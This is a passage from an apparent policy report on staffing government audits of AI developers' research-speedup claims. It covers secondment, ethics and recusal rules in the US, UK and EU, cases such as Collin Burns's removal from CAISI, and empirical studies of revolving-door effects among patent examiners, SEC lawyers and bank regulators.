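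The Tech Force is the closest large programme to this. According to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), it is recruiting more than 100 managers from partner companies, including OpenAI and xAI. The managers take unpaid leave, receive a government salary and keep their unvested shares. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, defends the arrangement in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, arguing that almost everyone the programme wants has such shares, that making people forfeit them would be unworkable and that restructuring them would be complicated. He also promises more exchange programmes.

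Lawyers who spoke to Nextgov/FCW were sceptical. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" there. Cynthia Brown, of a Washington watchdog organisation, asked why the government was replacing technologists it already had with people who might still be beholden to a company. More than 20,000 technologists had left government the previous year under pressure from the administration.

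The objections would be stronger for an audit, because an evaluator of frontier developers would almost daily face decisions that affect OpenAI, whereas a Tech Force manager who modernises a benefits system may never face one.

The U.S. Army's Detachment 201 recruits technology executives as part-time reserve officers. The first four, sworn in as lieutenant colonels in June 2025, included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, according to the Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). Three more joined in June 2026. The recruits advise senior officers. The Next Web notes that the executives' companies hold billions of dollars in defence contracts.

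The Army began without clear rules on recusal, which means staying out of decisions in which an officer has a personal interest. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that nearly all its sources had criticised the launch. A year later, an Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026) that recusal was mandatory, that officers had to disclose their finances confidentially, and that lawyers reviewed every task. The law also barred the officers from choosing vendors.

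One of the first four officers, Shyam Sankar, is chief technology officer of Palantir, a software company that sells AI systems to the military. The Army's technology chief told DefenseScoop that Sankar could not deal with AI programmes as a reservist but had been very helpful on managing talent. The restriction may well protect the Army from favouritism, but it also keeps Sankar from advising on the subject he presumably knows best. Strict recusal would have a similar effect on a researcher borrowed to judge speedup claims.

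### What a borrowed researcher would bring

The main argument for secondment is that borrowed staff would have current knowledge. A government can borrow someone for six months and then ask for a replacement, before the first person's knowledge becomes outdated. The government also needn't create a permanent post with exceptional pay, which colleagues might resent.

Borrowing staff could also be quick. The prime minister's office reached the interview stage in three weeks, and US agencies don't need OPM's approval for an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. A government could start work with secondees while it recruited permanent staff.

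The obvious objection is that secondees whose promotions, bonuses and future share grants depend on the developer have reason to protect it, even if it never asks them to. Most would probably try to be fair, but much of an audit depends on judgement, and people are easily convinced by their own employer's explanations, especially ones they helped to write.

Secondees also take knowledge back to the developer. Some of it benefits the public. For instance, a researcher who has seen how badly worded surveys mislead evaluators might help the developer write better ones. But the researcher would also know how the government chooses projects to inspect and which gaps it tends to miss, and the developer could use this to prepare for the next audit without falsifying any records.

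The government would also depend on the developers' goodwill. The companies decide whom to nominate, and may prefer to keep their best researchers or to send people who share management's view of regulation. Under the American exchanges, either side can usually end an assignment at any time. Suppose two companies each lend a team two researchers, and these four are its only frontier specialists. If one company recalls its staff after an unwelcome finding, the team loses half its specialists mid-project. UK AISI has reportedly already lost access to one of Anthropic's models, so a developer withdrawing cooperation is a fairly realistic danger.

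### Who may audit whom

The simplest safeguard is to bar borrowed staff from auditing their own employer. But they would then audit its competitors and see their staff surveys, chip records and failed experiments, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

Suppose five developers each lend one researcher, the government audits each developer twice a year, and each audit team includes one secondee. That makes ten audits a year, so each secondee joins two. If no secondee audits the same company twice, every developer shows its records to researchers from two rivals in the first year and from all four by the end of the second.

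A promise of confidentiality would not solve this. It could deter a returning researcher from copying a document or describing a rival's method. But a researcher who knew that the rival had spent three months on a failed idea could steer their own team away from it, and nobody could prove why. Anthropic, which redacted METR's published evidence to keep it from competitors, would have even more reason to refuse a competitor's employee access to the unredacted version.

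The trade-secret bar in the American exchanges seems to rule out such assignments anyway. Under the U.S. Code and the statute for the defence exchange, secondees may not see nonpublic information of commercial value to their home company, which clearly includes a rival's research records. If their loyalty also disqualifies them from auditing their own company, they cannot do the central part of a speedup audit at any company. A special government employee would not necessarily face the same bar, but the rival could still object.

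Assigning the researcher to audit a rival also changes the direction of the bias. If a high estimate would bring restrictions on the rival, the researcher's employer gains from a high estimate. If the rival is about to sell shares, the employer may gain from a low one. If a researcher from the rival will audit the employer next, both researchers may prefer to be lenient.

A biased evaluator could change the result without inventing anything. In the earlier calculation, a modest change in the exponent on labour decided whether Anthropic had passed its threshold, and the government would want a secondee to estimate that exponent.

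The problem is worse if some developers refuse to lend anyone. If only one agrees, its researchers could inspect all four competitors, while the team auditing that developer would have no borrowed researcher. A government could require every developer to take part, but it would then rely on reluctant companies to choose suitable people.

### Mixed teams and advisers

One remedy is to put secondees from two rivals on the same team, under government staff who make the final judgement. Each secondee could estimate the exponent and write down their reasons before seeing the other's answer. If the estimates differed widely, the government would know not to rely on either. But in the five-company example, this arrangement would expose every developer's records to all four rivals within the first year. Agreement between the secondees would also be weak evidence, since all the developers may want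 to avoid regulation.

Mixed teams therefore reduce bias towards any one company but worsen the risk of leaked secrets. Government staff also need enough expertise to overrule the secondees, and a government with many such experts would have less need to borrow staff.

It seems better to let secondees advise without seeing any developer's confidential records. They could explain in general terms how teams request chips, what usually delays an experiment and which records an evaluator should ask for. They could also write practice audits with invented data and hidden errors for government staff to find. A three-month secondment might be long enough for this, and the trade-secret bar would matter much less.

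This wouldn't remove every conflict. Secondees still owe their employer confidentiality, so they could describe the kinds of records a developer keeps but not their contents. They might also leave out records that would embarrass their company. The government could ask researchers from several developers for separate lists and request everything that appears on any of them. One honest adviser would then be enough to reveal a type of record the others left out.

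Advisers would be less help with the final estimate, because judging how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from additional chips requires studying Anthropic's chip records. Removing the company's name might not keep those records confidential, since there are few frontier developers and an experienced researcher could probably guess whose they were. So the team would still need a few specialists of its own who had left the industry.

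### Universities and firms outside the frontier

Universities can also lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and their researchers have less to gain from a developer's success than its own employees do. University economists and statisticians could do the parts of an audit of AI's effect on research speed that don't require frontier AI experience. The agency can reimburse the university for the researcher's salary, so the researcher needn't take a pay cut.

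But a university employer doesn't guarantee independence. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that the Biden White House borrowed Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying him, and the government reimbursed the university each month. Almost all of his research centre's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also a major early investor in Anthropic.

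Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that such arrangements let large AI companies influence policy from the inside. Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The documents show a chain of financial ties, but not that the foundation or Anthropic directed his work. Buchanan was also helping to make policy, including limits on chip exports to China, rather than auditing a company. Still, a government that borrows evaluators from universities should ask who funds their research groups as well as who pays their salaries.

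Firms other than frontier developers could offer more technical experience. The Tech Force's partners include Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Databricks, a data company that has trained its own language models. OPM later added Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent. Their engineers could help evaluators check chip records or the quality of AI-written code.

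But many of these firms have a stake in the developers' success. Nvidia sells them chips, Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI. A bank or a drug company with a large machine learning team would have fewer ties, but its staff would probably know less about frontier training runs.

Federally funded research centres may offer the best combination. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are such centres, and their staff work for contractors, so federal salary scales don't directly apply. A laboratory could hire a researcher who had resigned from a developer, then lend that person to CAISI after the 90 days in a career post that the Act requires. The wait would use up about an eighth of the two years for which the researcher's knowledge stays current.

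The researcher would still lose any unvested shares, so this wouldn't attract everyone. OPM also warns agencies not to use the programme to help people change careers or get around staffing limits. The laboratory would therefore need real work for the researcher, such as studying how large training runs use computing power. The researcher would return to that work after the audit, with no developer holding their old job open.

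## Which conflicts of interest arise, and how well do the rules contain them?

A researcher who resigns from an AI developer to audit claims that AI speeds up research may still own the developer's shares, have friends there, resent its managers or hold firm views about where AI is heading. American, British and European rules deal fairly well with shares, less well with friendships and grievances, and mostly don't address beliefs. The usual remedy is recusal, which often removes the person who knows the company best.

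### Four kinds of conflict

Shares are the easiest conflict to spot. Suppose an evaluator at CAISSI keeps $800,000 in shares of a developer and helps to audit it. If the finding moves the share price by 5%, the evaluator gains or loses $40,000, about a fifth of a year's salary at the centre's top advertised rate. It is less obvious which finding they would prefer, because a high estimate of the speedup might excite investors or bring restrictions that frighten them. Unvested shares create the same problem, as they would for a secondee whom the developer still pays.

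In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this conflict of interest in his own move from a large funder of AI safety work to an AI developer. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford for Anthropic's equity to lose value, but he acknowledged that some risk of distorted incentives would remain. A reader asked why he would take equity at all, arguing that someone who evaluates a model shouldn't stand to lose huge sums by finding it unsafe. That objection is even stronger for a government evaluator, whom the public pays to be impartial.

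Loyalty to former colleagues is harder to measure. An evaluator who has sold all their shares in the company may still have trained models with the people who answered the staff survey. The evaluator may accept those people's explanations too readily, and find it awkward to tell them that half of their additional experiments were useless. If the evaluator helped design the company's method for measuring AI's contribution, they may also have to judge their own work.

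A grievance or an old rivalry can instead bias an evaluator against a company. Someone who left after losing an argument over safety may assume that managers are hiding something. Someone who spent years at OpenAI competing with Anthropic may doubt Anthropic's figures because their own team never matched them. Suspicion helps an evaluator look for missing records, but it does more harm when they estimate how much labour contributes to progress, because that estimate relies so much on judgement.

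Evaluators may also have committed themselves to a view of AI risk, or depend on a funder who holds one. A researcher who has argued for years that AI will soon automate research has a reputation at stake in an audit of whether this is happening, and so does a prominent sceptic. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could end humanity, told Axios in September 2026 that he had left two months before his equity would have vested and no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This removes one obvious reason to doubt his impartiality, but a developer would still object if a government chose him to audit it, because he has taken a public position on the danger.

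### What American law requires

The main American rule is a criminal law, section 208 in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It bars federal officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a matter in which they have a financial interest. The ban covers advice and investigation as well as decisions, so an evaluator could break it without helping to write the final audit. It also applies to the financial interests of a spouse, a minor child and any organisation with which the official has arranged a future job. The ban could therefore apply to an evaluator who has a right to return to a job at a developer, even if the evaluator owns no shares in it. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it is wilful.

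The ban can cover work on companies whose shares the evaluator doesn't own. If restrictions on OpenAI would directly and predictably raise Anthropic's value, an Anthropic shareholder may have to stay out of OpenAI's audit too. Under the government's ethics regulations, section 208 can also apply to work on rules for a small group of companies, so the same shareholder might be barred from helping write a standard audit method for frontier developers.

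The official responsible for an appointment can waive the ban in advance if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the evaluator's integrity. Agencies must release these waivers on request, though they can withhold some details. Prosecutions are rare. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, from TRAC, a research organisation that tracks federal enforcement, lists two prosecutions under section 208 in fiscal year 2026. This might be because ethics officials resolve most conflicts early, or because most violations go undetected.

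Selling the shares ends the conflict but can bring a large tax bill. A certificate of divestiture postpones part of that bill. If the Office of Government Ethics agrees that an official needs to sell, and the official reinvests the proceeds in US government securities or diversified funds within 60 days, they owe no capital gains tax until they sell the new investments. On a gain of $750,000, at a federal rate of 23.8%, this postpones about $180,000 in tax.

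The official must obtain the certificate before selling, and a recruit who sells before joining the government generally doesn't qualify. Special government employees don't qualify either. The certificate doesn't postpone the income tax due when shares vest or compensate a recruit for forfeiting unvested ones.

A separate rule covers recent employers, even when the official has no money at stake. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), officials should stay out of a matter involving a company they worked for within the past year if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. An audit of a single developer would clearly be such a matter. The regulation gives the example of an electronics company's vice president who joins the Federal Aviation Administration. Even after cutting all financial ties, and regardless of their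 reputation for honesty, this person shouldn't help administer a contract on which the company is a major subcontractor.

One year may be long enough for loyalty to a former employer to fade, but friendships can last longer. In another of the regulation's examples, a Defense Department official is testing a jet engine made by a division that the official's lifelong best friend runs. The regulation doesn't automatically treat friendship as a conflict, but the official could justifiably decide to step aside. Protection against loyalty to former colleagues therefore depends largely on evaluators reporting their own friendships. The same provision could cover grievances, which people are probably less willing to admit than friendships.

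According to a note at the end of the regulation, it doesn't require officials to stay out of a matter because of their political, religious or moral views. It does cover organisations in which an official is an active participant, such as one whose fundraising they lead. An evaluator who thinks AI is dangerous can therefore audit a developer, but might have to stay out of a matter if they run a campaign group that is a party to it.

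Developers could also buy goodwill by making a large payment to an employee who is leaving for government. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary payments from former employers* disqualifies officials for two years from matters involving a former employer that made them such a payment before they joined the government. The rule covers payments over $10,000 that fall outside the company's normal pay arrangements and that the company decided on after learning of the government job.

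A developer might let a departing researcher's remaining shares vest early as a favour. A researcher who accepted would have to stay out of audits of that developer for roughly as long as their inside knowledge stayed current. A developer could make the offer just to keep a well-informed critic away, so an agency should warn recruits before they sign anything.

### Britain and the European Union

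Britain leaves more to individual departments. The Civil Service Management Code requires officials to declare any shares or business interests, their own or their immediate family's, that they could further through their position. They must follow their department's instructions on whether to keep or sell those interests, and must not take part in decisions that could affect the value of their investments. A breach is normally a disciplinary matter rather than a crime. The code sets no fixed period for staying away from a former employer.

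This flexibility suits a small team, because managers can decide how much a tie matters to a particular audit. But outsiders can't easily check whether the managers decided well. UK AISI employs former developer staff, so it must face such decisions regularly. It doesn't appear to publish how many of its staff own shares in developers or how often they recuse themselves from work involving a former employer.

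The EU's Staff Regulations apply to the AI Office's officials and, with some adaptations, its contract agents. They bar staff from handling a matter in which a personal interest, particularly a family or financial one, could impair their independence. Staff also may not keep an interest in a company under their institution's authority if the kind or size of that interest might impair their independence. The AI Office enforces the AI Act against frontier developers, so someone who used to work for one and still holds a large stake in it would probably have to sell that stake, even if colleagues audited the developer.

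The AI Act adds a scientific panel of independent experts, who advise the AI Office on general-purpose models and can alert it to serious risks. Members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and must publish a declaration of their interests. This rule covers far more companies than the frontier developers. Read strictly, it could exclude a professor who consults for a firm that sells AI for reading X-rays, even if the professor has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic. The Act doesn't rule out people with strong views on AI risk, and a panel without them would probably lack some of the field's best-informed researchers.

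### Private shares and listed shares

An evaluator can't always sell shares in a private company when the rules require it. The company may have to approve the buyer, or may let employees sell only at occasional events it organises. CCStartup, a start-up news site, described Anthropic in 2026 as fighting over who could sell its shares while it raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. Three months earlier the valuation had been $380 billion. Someone who had to sell in February would have received roughly 40% of the May price, losing about $485,000 on shares worth $800,000 in May. That loss is a far bigger deterrent than the tax.

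A private company can also have unusual power over former staff. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten to take back vested equity from departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised, dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. An evaluator under such an agreement would have had a financial reason to avoid a harsh finding, even one that had no effect on the share price.

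Anthropic's public offering, which Fortune put at $81 billion in November 2026, removes some of these difficulties. Listed shares have a visible price, and their owners can normally sell them without the company's approval. American ethics rules also exempt small holdings of listed shares, but not shares in a private start-up. The limit has long been $15,000 for a matter involving a specific company. But staff of a newly listed company usually have to wait up to about six months before selling, so a researcher who joined CAISSI the week after the offering might arrive with shares they couldn't yet sell.

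Once a developer is publicly listed, evaluators who learned that its research was much faster or slower than it had told investors could also profit by trading its shares or tipping off a friend. Insider trading law covers government employees, but the agency would also need to record who saw the result before publication. Google DeepMind's staff already receive publicly traded shares in Alphabet. Alphabet has also invested in Anthropic, so an ethics official may need to consider an evaluator's Alphabet shares before assigning them to Anthropic's audit.

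### When the best-informed evaluators have to stay out

Recusal is harder for a small audit team to absorb than for a large agency. Suppose a team has only three frontier specialists, two who left Anthropic and one who left OpenAI, all within the past year. The former OpenAI researcher has sold their shares. The table shows how many specialists could join each audit.

| Developer under audit | Former Anthropic staff have sold their shares | Former Anthropic staff have kept their shares |
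| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 0 |
| Any other developer | 3 | 1 |

The last column assumes that an audit of any rival would directly affect the value of Anthropic's shares. An ethics official might not accept that for every audit, but where the assumption holds, keeping the shares limits staffing more than having worked for the company does. Once everybody has sold their shares, each audit has at least one specialist who can work on it.

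That specialist would never have worked for the company under audit, though. Someone from OpenAI would understand large training runs but would be less likely to notice if Anthropic left out one kind of record, because they wouldn't know it existed.

In the United States, the recusal period lasts a year from the day the researcher resigned from the developer. If their inside knowledge stays useful for two years, they cannot use it on the company they know best for half of that time. If hiring takes six months after they resign, the restriction covers only their first six months in government, but their knowledge also goes unused while they wait to be hired.

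Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods both for people who move from industry to auditing and for those who move back. They are writing about private auditors and are concerned with credibility. Credibility matters because a developer that disliked a finding would point out that one of its former employees, or a rival's, had helped write it. But a long cooling-off period would leave the team with experts whose knowledge of the company was two or three models out of date.

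An American agency can make an exception and let someone work on a former employer's case if the government's need for them outweighs the doubts about their impartiality. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency can consider how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion the person would have, and how difficult it would be to give the work to somebody else. In one example, the Securities and Exchange Commission might let a new employee who recently left a brokerage house review one of the brokerage's routine filings, but not investigate it for insider trading.

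A speedup audit that could trigger restrictions is closer to the investigation, because it is sensitive and its most important estimate depends heavily on judgement. The agency could still authorise a narrower role. A former Anthropic researcher might explain what the company's records mean and check the list of documents for gaps, while colleagues estimated how much of the speedup AI caused. The colleagues would record the researcher's advice so that a reviewer could see how it affected the result. The agency would still have much of the researcher's useful knowledge, and the person most open to suspicion would not make the final estimate.

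Even without an exception, a researcher who had sold their shares could help write general guidance on auditing, because the recent-employer rule covers only matters involving specific parties. The guidance might list the records that any large research team should have, without mentioning Anthropic. A government could also recruit from more developers and stagger the arrivals, so that it always had someone from each company who had passed the one-year mark. This would be hard with only three or four specialists.

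### The removal of Collin Burns

Collin Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic when the Commerce Department chose him to lead CAISI. The Washington Post gives the fullest account of what followed, summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Burns started on Monday 20 April, and the White House pushed him out on Thursday. One of the Post's anonymous sources said officials had asked him to resign that afternoon. According to the sources, officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic, and some senior White House figures had not known about his selection in advance.

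Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported for the Daily Signal that the Commerce Department had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Daily Signal first reported that Burns would leave CAISI, but later corrected the story.

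These accounts disagree less than they seem to. New employees often spend their first week onboarding, so Burns could have started work on Monday and still been onboarding on Thursday. The Commerce Department praised Fall's scientific leadership but didn't explain why it had changed its mind about Burns, while the Post's sources did give a reason. Later reports mostly repeat one version or the other. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* followed the Daily Signal, for instance, while Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributed the removal to Burns's ties to Anthropic.

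Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

The public evidence that Burns gave up equity comes from Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. Ball wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job, and that his country had rewarded him with "a punch in the face". Burns doesn't appear to have confirmed the details publicly, so it is unclear how much the stock was worth and whether he sold vested shares, forfeited unvested ones or both. If he forfeited unvested shares, resigning from the government wouldn't have brought them back.

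Burns had a conflict of interest because he had worked for Anthropic within the past year. The impartiality rule would probably have kept him out of decisions about the company until early 2027 unless the department authorised him to take part. CAISI deals with only a few frontier developers, so a director who couldn't discuss one of the most important would have been at a considerable disadvantage. The White House, which was in a legal fight with Anthropic, might also reasonably have worried about how the appointment looked.

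But the department must have known where Burns worked when it chose him, and he could have used the ordinary remedies of selling any remaining shares and leaving Anthropic's cases to a deputy for a year. None of the accounts mentions an ethics official who found these measures inadequate, or any concern about his earlier work for OpenAI, which would have raised a similar question of loyalty if he had left OpenAI recently enough.

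The administration was more relaxed about other people's ties to AI companies. The venture capitalist David Sacks had advised the president on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee, with written waivers that let him keep some investments after selling others. In March 2026 he moved to an advisory council on science and technology, whose members would include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). Since the White House welcomed the head of an AI developer as an adviser, it can't have objected to industry ties in general. However, advising a president is different from running an evaluation centre, and section 208 has a special waiver for members of advisory committees.

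Politics therefore explains the removal better than a conflict of interest does. Ball thought it obvious that Burns had lost the job because of his association with Anthropic, and called the decision "a dumb but predictable own goal". The motive is uncertain, mainly because the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources. Ethics rules offer little protection against this kind of removal. They also offer little protection against political pressure, such as the White House's request for informal reports, which needn't give any evaluator a financial conflict.

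### Hogarth's shares and Christiano's beliefs

Britain handled a larger set of financial interests in 2023, when it chose Ian Hogarth to chair the Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became UK AISI. Hogarth was a technology investor who had backed dozens of AI start-ups. The government said he had agreed to several measures to manage potential conflicts, including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe.

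The agreement was a sensible compromise. It covered the companies the taskforce was most likely to examine and let Britain use the knowledge of someone who had followed the field closely for years. But it didn't require him to stop investing in technology altogether, and start-ups that build products on other companies' models can also gain or lose from AI policy. Outsiders had to trust the department to judge which of his remaining interests mattered.

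Selling shares also did not address concerns about Hogarth's public views. Two months before his appointment, he had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". Critics who thought such warnings exaggerated could fairly ask whether the taskforce would assess the evidence with an open mind. But the government wanted somebody who took the danger seriously, and his position was public before he started.

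A similar dispute broke out in the United States over Paul Christiano. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment to the US AI Safety Institute. They feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, would compromise the institute's objectivity. They also worried about longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a moral priority. Christiano had publicly estimated the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. The Commerce Department appointed him head of AI safety in April.

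Christiano's defenders had a strong argument. He had helped develop the standard method of training AI models from human feedback, and had founded the research organisation that METR later split from. Few people knew more about testing models for dangerous abilities. A rule that disqualified anyone who had publicly estimated the risk would exclude many of the field's most careful thinkers, but admit people who had kept equally strong views private.

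Critics still had reason to worry about an institute whose senior staff all came from the same intellectual circle, because nobody there might challenge a shared assumption about how quickly AI would accelerate research. Adding a well-informed sceptic would address this better than excluding Christiano. In a speedup audit, he and the sceptic could write down in advance what evidence would change their minds, and the agency could publish both estimates if they still disagreed.

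Christiano also had a more concrete tie to Anthropic, as a trustee of the trust that elects some of its directors. He stepped down to join the government. The American rule on recent relationships covers service as a trustee as well as ordinary employment, but the trust is separate from the company, so an ethics official would have had to decide whether a one-year recusal from the trust's affairs should also cover Anthropic's.

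### Fellows with outside funders

Funders create a less direct conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. After Politico described the network in 2023, critics argued that the fellows were drawing attention away from present harms such as discrimination and toward speculative catastrophes. They also suspected that strict licensing rules would help established developers, including some with ties to the foundation. Horizon replied that its funders didn't direct the fellows' work. The fellows brought technical knowledge to offices that had very little.

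Ben Buchanan's loan from Georgetown University raised similar questions. According to the Washington Examiner, Jason Matheny, the founding director of the Georgetown research centre Buchanan came from, hired him. The centre received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House.

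The Examiner countered critics such as Senator Ted Cruz by noting that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan may well have favoured limits on chip exports to China regardless of who paid for his research centre. He also pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to bring in AI experts.

American conflict rules would cover only the nearest part of this chain. Section 208 counts the financial interests of an official's current employer, which in Buchanan's case was Georgetown. It doesn't automatically extend to a foundation that funds the university, or to a company in which the foundation's donor has invested. Extending it that far could disqualify a large share of academics, because AI companies and their investors fund so much research.

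Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. This removed his personal profit, but if the charity still holds the shares, it can afford more grants when Anthropic's value rises, and some of those grants may go to people who study or evaluate the company. Researchers who hope for a grant could therefore have an indirect interest in Anthropic's success, even if they have never spoken to the donor.

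Disclosure is a more practical remedy than disqualification. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be required to disclose their financial relationships, and a government could also ask its evaluators to name the main funders of their recent work. It would need to ask about companies as closely as about foundations. In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped pay for another group of AI fellows in Congress, and some of those companies had a far more direct stake in the rules than Open Philanthropy did.

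## Do evaluators who may later work for a developer go easier on it?

Some regulators favour their future employers. American patent examiners approve noticeably more applications from law firms that later hire them. Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, however, seem to have been tougher if they later joined firms that specialise in SEC cases. Nobody appears to have studied AI evaluators, but their situation looks more like the patent examiners'. Current rules would rarely stop an evaluator from joining a developer they had just audited.

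### Why a future job could make an evaluator stricter

Suppose an evaluator at CAISSI is helping to audit Anthropic and hopes to work there in two years. They might accept the company's explanations too readily or avoid asking awkward questions. But developers want capable researchers, so the evaluator might instead look for errors that others had missed. They might also favour a complicated audit method, because companies would later pay for someone who understood it.

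*Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) showed why a government might tolerate some staff moving to the companies they regulate. In the model, regulators who study an industry to become more employable also get better at their present job. They may regulate more aggressively too, because that shows the company how well qualified they are. The government benefits from the extra effort without paying for it.

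Che also finds, more surprisingly, that even the chance of a corrupt deal can help the government. A regulator who wants to trade silence for a reward must first discover something worth hiding, so they search harder. Some of the deals then fall through. For example, an unmotivated evaluator might find two of the ten problems in a company's records and report both. One who hopes for a deal might find six and hide three, so the government learns of three. But if they hid five, the government would learn of only one, fewer than from the unmotivated evaluator.

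The argument depends on why companies hire former regulators. If companies want technical skill, a regulator has reason to build and show it. If they want someone with friends in the agency, the regulator gains more from being agreeable.

Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, gives another reason to tolerate regulators moving to industry, based on repeated dealings between utilities and their regulators. A utility may hesitate to invest if it expects the next regulator to treat it badly, and regulators' prospects of future industry jobs can help sustain cooperation. A developer might similarly open its records more willingly to evaluators who expect to work in the industry again, though possibly because it expects them to be lenient.

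Evaluators can go easy on a developer without any secret agreement. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that people can learn what companies reward from past hiring and industry norms. An evaluator who sees that a developer hired two agreeable colleagues but not a difficult one can infer that being agreeable helps. The evaluator need not speak to anyone at the developer to learn this, so investigators would have no incriminating message to find.

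### Patent examiners and their future employers

The strongest evidence of favouritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Most inventors file through a law firm, which gains when an examiner approves the application.

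Examiners approved 12.6% to 17.6% more applications from firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The lowest estimate compares an examiner's decisions about the future employer with the same examiner's decisions about other firms and adjusts for each firm's usual success rate, so generous examiners or unusually good law firms can't explain it. The office also assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not choose easy cases from a firm they liked.

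Several further results make it less likely that examiners came to admire a firm's work, and for that reason both approved its applications and wanted a job there. The examiners who left were also more generous, by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points, to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, where they might have applied for jobs. They also favoured firms near the university where they had studied, whereas examiners who stayed at the patent office didn't. The favouritism was strongest in years when law firms were hiring many examiners.

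The decisions seem to have been worse as well as more lenient. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, a common measure of patent quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that these findings don't prove explicit deals, since a tacit understanding would produce the same pattern.

### Lawyers, bank regulators and credit analysts

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It follows 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The study measures toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive. It doesn't use wins and losses because 93% of the cases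 settled.

Lawyers who left for private firms of any kind obtained higher damages in cases with damages, but otherwise did about the same as their colleagues. The difference was clearer for those who joined firms with a lot of SEC work. Compared with joining a firm with a median amount of SEC work, joining one at the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

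These lawyers may have worked harder to impress specialist firms, or the best lawyers may have won more and received better offers, though the result held after several attempts to control for ability. On a few measures, lawyers who later joined specialist firms seemed more lenient if they worked in Washington or if their new firm employed many former SEC lawyers. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither tougher nor softer than the rest, which is mildly reassuring about evaluators who come from developers.

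The study's main weakness is that it covers only cases the SEC has already filed, so it would miss a lawyer who persuaded colleagues to leave a company alone. An evaluator could do a developer a similar favour by never asking for a particular record. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, also examined how the study measured career incentives and the quality of oversight. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still considered the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

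In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used about 34,000 career histories from a professional networking site to compare moves into and out of bank regulation with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. When enforcement was heavy, somewhat more regulators left for the private sector, and many more people joined the regulatory agencies. If regulators went easy on banks in return for jobs, fewer should have left at those times.

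Lucca and colleagues think this fits "regulatory schooling", in which people join an agency to learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge. They describe their evidence as somewhat naive and accept that it can't rule out individual favours. Even if a state's regulators were strict overall, one examiner could protect the bank he hoped to join without much changing the state's totals.

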